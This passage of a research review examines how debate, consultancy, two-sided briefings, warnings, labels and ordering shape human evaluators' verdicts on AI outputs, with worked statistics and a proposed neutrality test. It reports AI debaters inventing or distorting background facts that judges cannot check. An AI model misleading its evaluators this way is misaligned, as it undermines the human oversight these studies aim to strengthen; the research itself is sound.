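The sceptics were nearly as accurate as the others before the debates (62.0% against 64.2%), so their general views had not led them to many more wrong answers on these claims. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people with strong opinions on a subject than about people committed to a wrong answer about a specific claim. Among judges who started out both wrong and highly confident, a third switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy. That difference could also be chance, but it is no evidence that debate is especially good at correcting confident mistakes.

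*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses subjects on which most people have only weak opinions, such as whether scientists have achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Its five experiments included 507 people, but the comparison between debate and consultancy is based on 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, in three rounds of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not rise after consultancy.

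The 16-point gain is less certain than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing, since the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%. People who started with the wrong general belief about the technology improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right.

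Both teams recorded how many people changed their answers. The last two columns below are new calculations from their published figures.

| Claims and briefing | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed their answer | Changes that were corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 26% | 63% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 37% | 48% |
| Technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 25% | 83% |
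| Technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 43% | 47% |

People changed their answers less often after a debate than after a consultancy, but the changes they made after a debate were usually from wrong to right. About half of the changes after a consultancy were corrections, roughly what one would expect if people tended to follow a consultant who was wrong half the time.

An organiser would have got the opposite impression from their confidence. In the technology experiment, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy, although accuracy fell slightly. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58% to 68%.

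Carro and colleagues also took the majority answer of three people who had read the same debate. It was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. AI judges responded less consistently than people, so experiments with them are a poor substitute for experiments with people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

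### When evaluators know the AI is usually right

Unlike a consultant who is randomly assigned an answer, most AI systems that evaluators judge choose their own answers and are often right. Evaluators know this, so they may trust the AI's answer before reading any argument.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) begins by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who talked to an AI answered questions better than either the people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model did worse. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises accuracy, but it leaves the model's answers unchecked on the questions where checking is most necessary.

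The researchers recruited 192 people for their first study and gave each of them four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers had already tested GPT-3.5 on the questions, and they chose each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Participants stated a probability for each answer, questioned the model, and then stated a new probability. Half of them also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation.

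People shifted less towards the model's answer when they read both arguments. Recchia and colleagues measured the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a person assigns to an answer. The average shift was 1.07 with the arguments and 1.60 without them. Someone who started at 50% confidence in the model's answer would end at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

When the model was wrong, people who had read arguments for both sides were also more accurate than people who had not, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the planned test showed no significant benefit. The model alone scored 75%, so neither group did better than someone who copied its answer every time. Telling participants that they could earn a bonus for good questioning made no clear difference.

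Across both groups, participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation and did not clearly contradict itself later. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or did both.

Calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, was worse with the arguments. Recchia and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The score was 0.376 for people who had read both sides and 0.329 for people who had not. The researchers point out that the two groups were about equally accurate, but the group without arguments was more confident in the model, and the model was usually right.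 With a less reliable model, the same confidence might have given that group the worse score.

This explanation seems incomplete. Someone who can't tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones gets the best Brier score by giving every answer a 75% chance of being correct. That is a log-odds of 1.10, almost exactly the average shift among people who read both sides. The other group's shift of 1.60 was larger than the model's record alone would justify. On average, the two-sided briefing brought people's reliance close to the right level. The worse score among people who read both sides suggests that their individual probabilities varied more around that average, and that some of the added doubt was about correct answers.

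### Research as a substitute for the other side

A briefing would not have to include the opposing case if evaluators could find it for themselves. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same paper, focuses on a second study relevant to whether they can.

In that study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each spent several weeks answering 48 questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right three times in four, and its reasoning. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. Half of them also received a list of AI-written suggestions about what to look up, but no one in either group saw an argument for the other answer.

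Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. The participants spent about 1,700 hours on research in total, and they would have done at least as well by copying the model. Research made them more confident in the model's answer when it was right and, to a lesser degree, when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing against it, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

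Finding no contradiction is some evidence for an answer, but only if the search would have had a fair chance of exposing a wrong one. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A rational person who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to 81%. When research exposes a wrong answer, their confidence in it should drop to zero. Their average confidence in wrong answers would therefore fall from 75% to 57%. Research cannot raise average confidence in wrong answers for any rational reader who starts with well-founded probabilities, but these participants' confidence rose.

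Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Their participants' comments fit this explanation, but the study design does not rule out others. The model was wrong on only 12 questions, and a quick search may mislead almost anyone on questions like those. Participants may also have trusted the model too little at first, so that research only raised their confidence to a reasonable level. A comparison group that worked without AI help had ten people, too few to settle the matter.

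For the 12 questions that the model had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions about what to look up were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The suggested checks came from the same model that had made the mistakes. With an argument for the other answer, people would at least have known what a contradiction might look like, but the study did not include one.

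### When arguing both sides fails

Two advocates with equal space can make a lopsided question look close, as in the experiment on false balance in expert opinion. How much this costs depends on how often the AI is right. When Si and colleagues replaced a single explanation with one for each side, accuracy rose by 21 points on claims where the single explanation had been wrong and fell by 14 points where it had been right. The gains and losses are equal when the AI is right 60% of the time:

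0.4 × 21 = 0.6 × 14

If the AI is right more often than that, showing both sides lowers accuracy. At the 78% ChatGPT achieved in that experiment, accuracy would fall by about six points. But if following a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as overruling a right one, two-sided explanations remain the better choice until the AI is right about 82% of the time.

This might suggest using two-sided briefings only for outputs the AI is unsure about. The AI was unsure about the hard sentences in the Google DeepMind study and judged 60.5% of them correctly. That is almost exactly the break-even point, so the small effect of paired fact-checks on those sentences is unsurprising.

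Debate also becomes less reliable when the advocates control the background facts. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge couldn't check. The debates by Carro and colleagues had no such safeguard, and participants were not supposed to look anything up. In a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, one AI stated that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde would have to guess which AI was making things up. This may help explain why accuracy reached only 57.6%, compared with 88% in the hidden-text debates, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

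Advocates can distort the background without inventing anything. In a debate about strawberries, one advocate could quote only 58.8 mg and the other only 5 mg, so a judge would see two extremes without learning what is typical. Neither advocate would have a reason to mention that "significant" has no fixed threshold, because that helps neither side.

A third danger is that evaluators dismiss both cases as salesmanship and keep their original opinion. In the debates by Carro and colleagues, 69 of the 92 judges kept their first answer, and 35 of those answers were wrong. Some may have weighed the arguments and found their own side stronger, so the figures don't show how many ignored the debate. For those who did, the briefing took time without correcting their mistakes.

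### Whether two sides make a briefing neutral

One claim for two-sided briefings is that they are neutral. A more modest claim is that each side cancels some of the other's influence. A simple equation helps to separate the two. After reading both cases, an evaluator's log-odds for one of the answers are

final = initial + information + push for − push against

The information term is the change in an evaluator's verdict that the arguments warrant, and each side's push is any further change caused by persuasion. A one-sided briefing has only one push. Adding an opponent makes the briefing neutral only if the two pushes cancel out, and evaluators learn something only if the information term is not zero.

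A briefing that argues both sides can still steer the verdict if one side uses a more persuasive style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that a persuasive style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

The claim that opposed arguments only cancel each other fits some of the evidence but understates what debate can do. If it were true, people who read both sides would be about as accurate as people who read neither. Judges who read debates with verified quotations from a hidden text were 88% accurate, compared with 60% for unaided judges, so those debates must have supplied a great deal of information. The COVID-19 and technology debates also seem to have informed people, since most changes of answer were corrections. But neither experiment had a group that answered twice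 without a briefing, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about the question again.

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the two arguments came closest to simply cancelling each other out. Reading both reduced the influence of the model's answer by a third, but overall accuracy did not clearly change. One likely reason is that participants could not check either argument against an outside source. The judges in the hidden-text debates had no access to the story either, but they knew the highlighted quotations were genuine.

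Reducing the AI's influence can still be worthwhile if evaluators would otherwise trust the AI more than its record warrants. An organiser can also do this by showing only the evidence, which helped raters more than the paired fact-checks did in the Google DeepMind study.

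## Expectations, warnings and the order of information

An accurate briefing that argues both sides fairly can still influence evaluators' verdicts. Evaluators may expect an answer from a famous model to be right before they have read it. A warning at the top of the page may make them doubt everything below it, and the first figure they see may affect how they interpret the next one.

### What evaluators expect of the system

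*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a description of a language model changes people's opinion of it. Before working with one of six models from the GPT and Claude families, each of 162 people read a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they would use, a third about a stronger model from the same family, and a third about a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might therefore think it was GPT-5.

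Participants rated the model before and after using it to recreate a picture, draft a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, those who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 5.33 among those who had read an accurate description and 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker model. The ratings moved closer together after use but still differed. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description did not significantly affect it.

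The claim in the paper's subtitle, that ratings reflect expectations more than performance, rests on how each person's opinion changed during the session. On a standardised scale, whether the model had met expectations predicted the change in both ratings (coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence), while the quality of the work did not (−0.01 and 0.11). The comparison favours expectations, partly because "It met my expectations" and "I think better of it now" are similar answers from the same person in the same session. The quality scores also came from GPT-5 and correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.3, so noise may have hidden part of a real relationship. The random assignment of descriptions is firmer evidence, and it shows that a label can affect people's view of an identical system.

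These participants rated a whole system after working with it. Expectations have less room to influence an evaluator who checks one sentence against a source. The description changed people's behaviour most on the acronym task, which has no right answers, but that task always came last, so the larger effect could be due to either the task's openness or the time participants had already spent with the system.

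Labels can also bias evaluators against AI. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred thesis passages labelled as human-written to identical passages labelled as AI-generated. In breast screening, some suspicion of AI seems to have been useful. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that, after a wrong first opinion, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the opinion came from an AI rather than a colleague. They also dismissed a few correct AI findings, and final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

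### When to name the system or state its accuracy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests reducing over-reliance by helping users form accurate expectations of a system. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the system's identity, or at least measuring what people expect of it. These approaches suit different uses of the verdicts.

If the organisers want to catch errors before anyone relies on an output, a truthful accuracy rate helps evaluators decide how readily to flag an error. The rate should come from similar outputs, as in "About 75% of this chatbot's sentences on nutrition are accurate." The chatbot's name is less useful because it mostly conveys a reputation.

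If the verdicts will measure the system's accuracy, the same statement spoils the measurement. Suppose two chatbots are each right 75% of the time, but raters with a d′ of 1 hear that the first is right 90% of the time and the second 50%. If the raters set the best criterion for that information, about −2.2 for the first chatbot and 0 for the second, they will accept 99% of the first chatbot's sentences and 60% of the second's. The chatbots would seem 39 points apart, and both results would appear to confirm what the raters had heard.

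Organisers who compare systems should hide the systems' names and accuracy rates from evaluators. This works only if evaluators can't recognise a model by its style, and regular users of a chatbot may be able to.

A fact-checker's record is a different matter, because raters need it to decide how much weight its verdict deserves.

### Examples in the instructions

Instructions also create expectations, particularly through their examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions given to crowd workers who helped build 14 language datasets. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one dominant word pattern, and in ten of the 14 datasets more than half of the examples did. The patterns were two to four words long and the examples were few, so workers could easily notice a pattern and copy it into the data.

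These workers were producing data, not judging AI outputs, but examples could narrow raters' attention in a similar way. If every "Inaccurate" example in the instructions contains a wrong number, raters may learn to check numbers and miss the doubtful word in the strawberry sentence, "significant". If nine examples in ten are inaccurate, raters may also expect most outputs to be inaccurate. Organisers can vary the types of error in the examples and include some accurate sentences that look suspicious.

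### Whether warnings help

A good warning makes people reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. If it lowers their trust in all advice, it only raises their threshold for accepting advice and doesn't help them tell good from bad.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested two kinds of warning on 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. After the advice, one group saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another group saw highlights on the words that the model had generated with low probability.

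The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, a person followed the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it, and the advice was good if it would have improved their estimate. The last two columns are new calculations from the published rates.

| Task and warning | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, no warning | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
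| Logic, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Logic, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Jars, no warning | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| Jars, highlighting | 80% | 58% | 0.64 | −0.52 |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer improved discrimination and barely changed the criterion. On the jars, the same disclaimer did not change discrimination but made people more reluctant to follow any advice. Highlighting mostly increased this reluctance on the logic questions and had very little effect on the jars.

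The favourable result is fragile because it comes from two questions, its p-value was 0.04 among many comparisons, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. One possible explanation is that a reminder to verify helps only when readers can check the answer, and they can check a logical argument line by line but can't count hidden jellybeans. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it fits the Google DeepMind study, in which a low confidence score, itself a kind of warning, did not stop raters from following the AI's mistakes.

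Bo and colleagues doubted that a fixed disclaimer would keep working once people had seen it many times. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, looked at where to put a disclaimer, using 52 people and short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But that measure is of little use, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from people who saw a banner at the top. One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which raised their confidence in it.

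### Naming the bias

Telling evaluators which bias to watch for may not protect them from it. In the debate experiment by Liu and colleagues, familiarity with a bias did not help judges resist it. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), a review of bias in the justice system, calls the belief that people can remove their biases by willpower an illusion. Trying to suppress a thought can make it more intrusive.

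Training might do more than a warning. The largest body of evidence comes from games and videos meant to protect people against misinformation, and it is disputed. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that participants became better at telling misinformation from reliable information without becoming more suspicious in general. Earlier re-analyses of the Bad News game had mostly found that players became more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that the choice of headlines can make results misleading. In the first large evaluation of the game, the researchers had invented the false headlines, whereas the true ones had been prominent in the news, so players could recognise the true headlines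 without any skill at detecting falsehood.

Feedback may be the part that helps. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment by Leder and others in which 2,558 people played Bad News and some also did exercises that told them whether they were right. Those who got feedback became slightly better at telling true headlines from false (by 0.06 standard deviations), while those who only played did not. Both groups became more suspicious, but the rise was about twice as large without feedback. The improvement is tiny, so it only suggests what to try next.

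*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the cadets less prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It attributes the difference to education and training. But cadets also differ from the public in age, selection and motivation, and the training was not randomly assigned.

### What people see first

Anchoring can occur even when people know the first number is meaningless. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) describes Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration. Participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, then estimated the actual percentage. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates.

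The first item in a briefing is usually relevant, so it should have some effect. It is harder to tell whether it has more effect because it came first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products on Amazon. Participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. The researchers had rewritten each summary in a positive and a negative version.

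The AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had roughly the same influence in either position. People also underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their opinion more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%.

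Some of the order effect may be sensible, because a summary of reviews adds less once someone has read several. To show a bias, the researchers would need to find that people who read the same two texts in different orders ended with different opinions. Their hypothesis was about final judgments, but they tested it by measuring how much opinions shifted after each source.

A similar difficulty affects studies of how much weight people give to advice. The usual measure is

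weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI predicts 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the AI's prediction has a weight of 0.5 because the pathologist moved halfway towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but even then the expert's own estimate counted for slightly more.

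Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring. But if two estimates are equally accurate and independent, the best policy is to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong prediction, which is clearer evidence of harm.

Experience seems to protect some people from bias, though Dror calls it a fallacy that experts are immune and cites research in which they were as susceptible as novices. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test on scans where the AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable either way. The study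 had only nine readers, so it can't settle whether experience protects against bias in general, but it suggests that the evaluators who most need a briefing may also be the easiest to mislead.

### Judging before seeing advice

An obvious protection is to have evaluators record a verdict before they see the AI's advice. With many approved products, radiologists already read the images without the AI and then review them again with its results, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*.

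Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an influential early test in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others worked with one of three designs meant to make them think. They either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to click to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

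When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, and 48% of the time across the three designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, 27% with the designs and 49% with no AI. The designs therefore prevented less than half of the drop in correct answers caused by the AI's wrong suggestions.

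Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient barely differed, at 56% and 57%, so the designs must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The published averages imply a fall from roughly 72% to 67% on those meals. Participants also found the designs more complex to use. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports making people stop and think, but not judging first in particular.

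Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered first, and without a warning people still followed bad advice on the logic questions 56% of the time. One group saw the reasoning about the jars without the final number, so they had to work it out themselves. They followed good and bad advice equally often (45%), so the extra effort discouraged them from using the advice without helping them judge it.

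*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians saw an AI's opinion on diagnostic cases either first or second. They scored 85% when they saw it first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. Clinicians with conventional resources alone scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. When the adviser is that much more accurate, holding on to a first guess lowers clinicians' scores.

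### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have turned judging first into a fuller procedure. Its purpose is to stop an examiner from reasoning backwards, from the suspect to the evidence. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's fingerprint may find its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues developed, works as follows:

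1. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene alone.
2. They record its features, before making any comparison.
3. They receive the suspect's print and compare the two.
4. They receive any other relevant information in an order fixed beforehand.
5. They log every change to the original finding, with the reason for it.

The examiner never receives information irrelevant to the task, such as the suspect's criminal record. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of expert work. A pathologist, for example, examines the body before reading anything else about the case.

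The expanded version orders information by three criteria, which *Operation makalu air crash* illustrates with the identification of crash victims from their teeth. Less biasing information comes before more biasing information, so the examiner should not learn about a distinctive gap in a missing person's teeth before examining the body. More objective material, such as a photograph, comes before less objective material, such as a handwritten dental chart. Essential facts, such as the materials in fillings and crowns, come before marginal ones, such as a history of gum disease. The criteria can conflict, because the most relevant fact is often also the most biasing.

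There is good evidence for the problem the procedure addresses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines showed confirmation bias. Dror reports that fingerprint experts have reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints when the surrounding story changed. In an experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, all innocent. They thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator if a computer had supposedly scored the match highly, although the scores were random.

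None of these studies compares examiners who use the procedure with examiners who don't. Withholding a criminal record hardly needs such a trial to justify it, since examiners can't be swayed by a fact they never learn. The claim that delaying relevant information helps is stronger, because examiners eventually see everything and the benefit depends on whether what they wrote down beforehand restrains their later judgment.

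One objection to having examiners record a finding first is that they may defend it even if it is poor. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, people who judged before seeing AI advice adopted correct advice that contradicted them only about a third of the time. Asking for a probability instead of a firm verdict might make revision easier.

Another objection is that releasing information in stages costs more. Someone has to manage the release, and the examiner has to write down several judgments instead of one, so a fixed budget covers fewer evaluations. The extra expense is easiest to justify where a missed error does serious harm.

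The most important objection for AI evaluation is that some evaluators can't form any view unaided. A first verdict from someone who has no idea how much vitamin C is in a strawberry is a guess, and recording it may only give them something to defend. They should be able to answer "Cannot tell", but they may not use that option if they know they will get AI help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports two experiments in which 36% and 44% of people declined to answer when they had no AI to consult. Almost nobody declined when they could consult one. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers did not make them significantly more likely to decline.

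### The strawberry page in sequence

Adapting the forensic procedure may avoid this problem. The examiner first describes the trace, before drawing any conclusion about the suspect. A rater can likewise describe a sentence without knowing whether it is true, and wait for the evidence before giving a verdict.

| Stage | What the rater sees | What the rater records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instructions, the labels and the sentence | The two claims, and what would make each one false |
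| 2 | The daily requirement of 40 mg, the quotations and the list of searches | A first verdict, with a probability |
| 3 | The AI's reasoning about each claim | Any change, with the reason |
| 4 | The AI's verdict of "Accurate", its 95% score and its past record | The final verdict, with the reason for any change |

At stage 1, a rater might write that the second claim would be false if a normal portion supplied only a small part of the daily requirement. This gives them a reason to look for the 5 to 50 mg range at stage 2, before the AI's summary draws their attention to 58.8 mg. Raters never see the chatbot's name. They can see its 75% accuracy rate at stage 4 if the aim is to catch errors, but should not see it at all if their verdicts will be used to evaluate the chatbot.

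The log also shows where an opinion moved. Suppose a rater is 60% sure after the quotations and 93% sure after the AI's verdict. That jump would be right if the AI were correct nine times in ten, for accurate and inaccurate sentences alike, and had reached its verdict independently:

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 13.5, which means odds of 13.5 to 1, or a probability of about 93%

But the AI worked from the same quotations the rater had just read, so its verdict adds less than an independent opinion would. A rater who moves that far is probably counting the same evidence twice.

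Anchoring can still occur within a stage. A rater may treat whichever figure they read first, 58.8 mg or the range, as the norm and the other as an exception. Presenting the two side by side, in the same units, reduces this effect.

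## How to test a briefing for neutrality

A briefing can steer evaluators even if its author has presented the evidence in stages, put the figures on a common scale and avoided loaded words. The best way to check for this is to test the briefing on people judging outputs whose correct verdicts the organisers already know.

### The main experiment

For raters who label sentences "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", the procedure is:

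1. Collect sentences whose correct labels experts have established, half accurate and half inaccurate. Use errors the chatbot really made, because planted ones may be easier to spot.
2. Try the sentences on some unaided people and drop any that nearly everyone gets right.
3. Ask each rater in the main experiment about relevant beliefs and experience.
4. Assign raters at random to three groups. One gets no briefing, one gets the proposed briefing, and one gets the same facts in different words or a different order.
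5. Tell all three groups that half the sentences are inaccurate and that both kinds of mistake count equally.
6. Count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, then calculate d′ and c for each group.
7. Repeat the comparison within each level of belief and experience.
8. Run the experiment again once the raters have had a few months of practice.

With half the sentences inaccurate and equal costs, the best c is 0, so the organisers can see whether a briefing moves raters towards it or away from it. Suppose the results are as follows:

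| Group | Inaccurate sentences accepted | Accurate sentences rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 50% | 31% | 59.5% | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Proposed briefing | 58% | 16% | 63% | 0.79 | −0.60 |
| Same facts, contrary evidence first | 42% | 24% | 67% | 0.91 | −0.25 |

The proposed briefing raises accuracy by 3.5 points over no briefing, but it also leads raters to accept more inaccurate sentences and moves c further from 0. The reordered version reduces both kinds of mistake and leaves c unchanged. The proposed order therefore steers raters, which a check of accuracy alone would miss, and the organisers have a better order available.

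Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, ran an experiment much like this. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the three designs with recommendations lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no help. The tools alone did not change c significantly. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but they estimated a very strict c of about 1.2 for people without help, so a somewhat lower threshold may have been an improvement. Whether it was depends on how often the themes were present and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

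The breakdown in step 7 is necessary because opposite effects can cancel out, as they did for mainstream judges and sceptics in the COVID-19 consultancies. Expertise may not protect raters. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task told the themes apart better, but this knowledge had no effect on c.

Practice can weaken or strengthen an effect. In the Google DeepMind study, the benefit of showing evidence shrank as raters gained experience. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their thresholds further between the training and test phases, but unaided people did not.

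Raters should learn the correct answers during the test only if they will also learn them on the job. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learned to distrust an AI adviser that was always wrong only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time still persuaded people in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time. If raters get no feedback on the job, a test with feedback would therefore make a briefing look safer than it is.

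### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose unaided raters accept 50% of inaccurate sentences, and the organisers want to detect a briefing that raises this to 58%. They will tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real shift of that size. Each group then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.42) / (0.58 − 0.50)² ≈ 605

independent judgments. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A shift of four points instead of eight would take about four times as many judgments.

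The 605 judgments cover only inaccurate sentences, so each group also needs about as many judgments of accurate ones. With 1,210 judgments per group, the margin of error would be roughly 0.1 for a difference in c and 0.2 for a difference in d′, which is small enough to detect shifts as large as those Benk and Miller found.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, because a lenient rater tends to be lenient every time. The required number has to be multiplied by

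1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per rater, and ρ measures how alike one rater's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different raters) to 1 (identical). If each rater judges 20 inaccurate sentences and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The test then needs about 1,755 judgments from 88 raters in each group, instead of 605 judgments from 31 raters. Giving each rater more sentences reduces the number of raters needed, but by less and less. With a ρ of 0.1, the organisers would need at least 61 raters per group however many sentences each one judged.

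Sentences differ too, so a thousand judgments of the same ten sentences provide little evidence of how the briefing would work on other sentences. Mixed-effects models, which estimate how much raters or items vary, can account for this variation. Benk and Miller used them to account for repeated judgments by the same person, and Jones and colleagues for differences between questions.

Testing whether a briefing affects subgroups differently takes even more judgments. If half the raters trust AI and half distrust it, detecting that a briefing shifts one half by eight points more than the other takes about four times as many judgments as detecting an eight-point shift overall.

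A briefing may shift verdicts even when a test finds no significant shift. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training people to recognise AI-generated images raised d′ by 0.36, while c fell by 0.12, which was not significant (p = 0.23). Those figures imply a 95% interval for the change in c of roughly −0.32 to 0.08, so the training may have made people considerably readier to call any image AI-generated. This would not be surprising, since the training showed them 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones.

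Organisers should decide beforehand how large a shift in verdicts they would tolerate, and pass the briefing only if the whole confidence interval for the shift falls inside that limit. If two wordings have the same effect and the limit is eight percentage points either way, each group needs about 820 independent judgments for an 80% chance of passing.

### The mirror test

Raters who copy a usually correct AI may look more discerning than they are. A mirror test exposes the copying. For each sentence, the same author writes one briefing arguing for "Accurate" and one arguing for "Inaccurate", and each rater sees one at random.

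Let T be the share of raters who give the verdict their briefing argued for when that verdict is right, and W the share who do so when it is wrong. Then

influence of the side = T + W − 1

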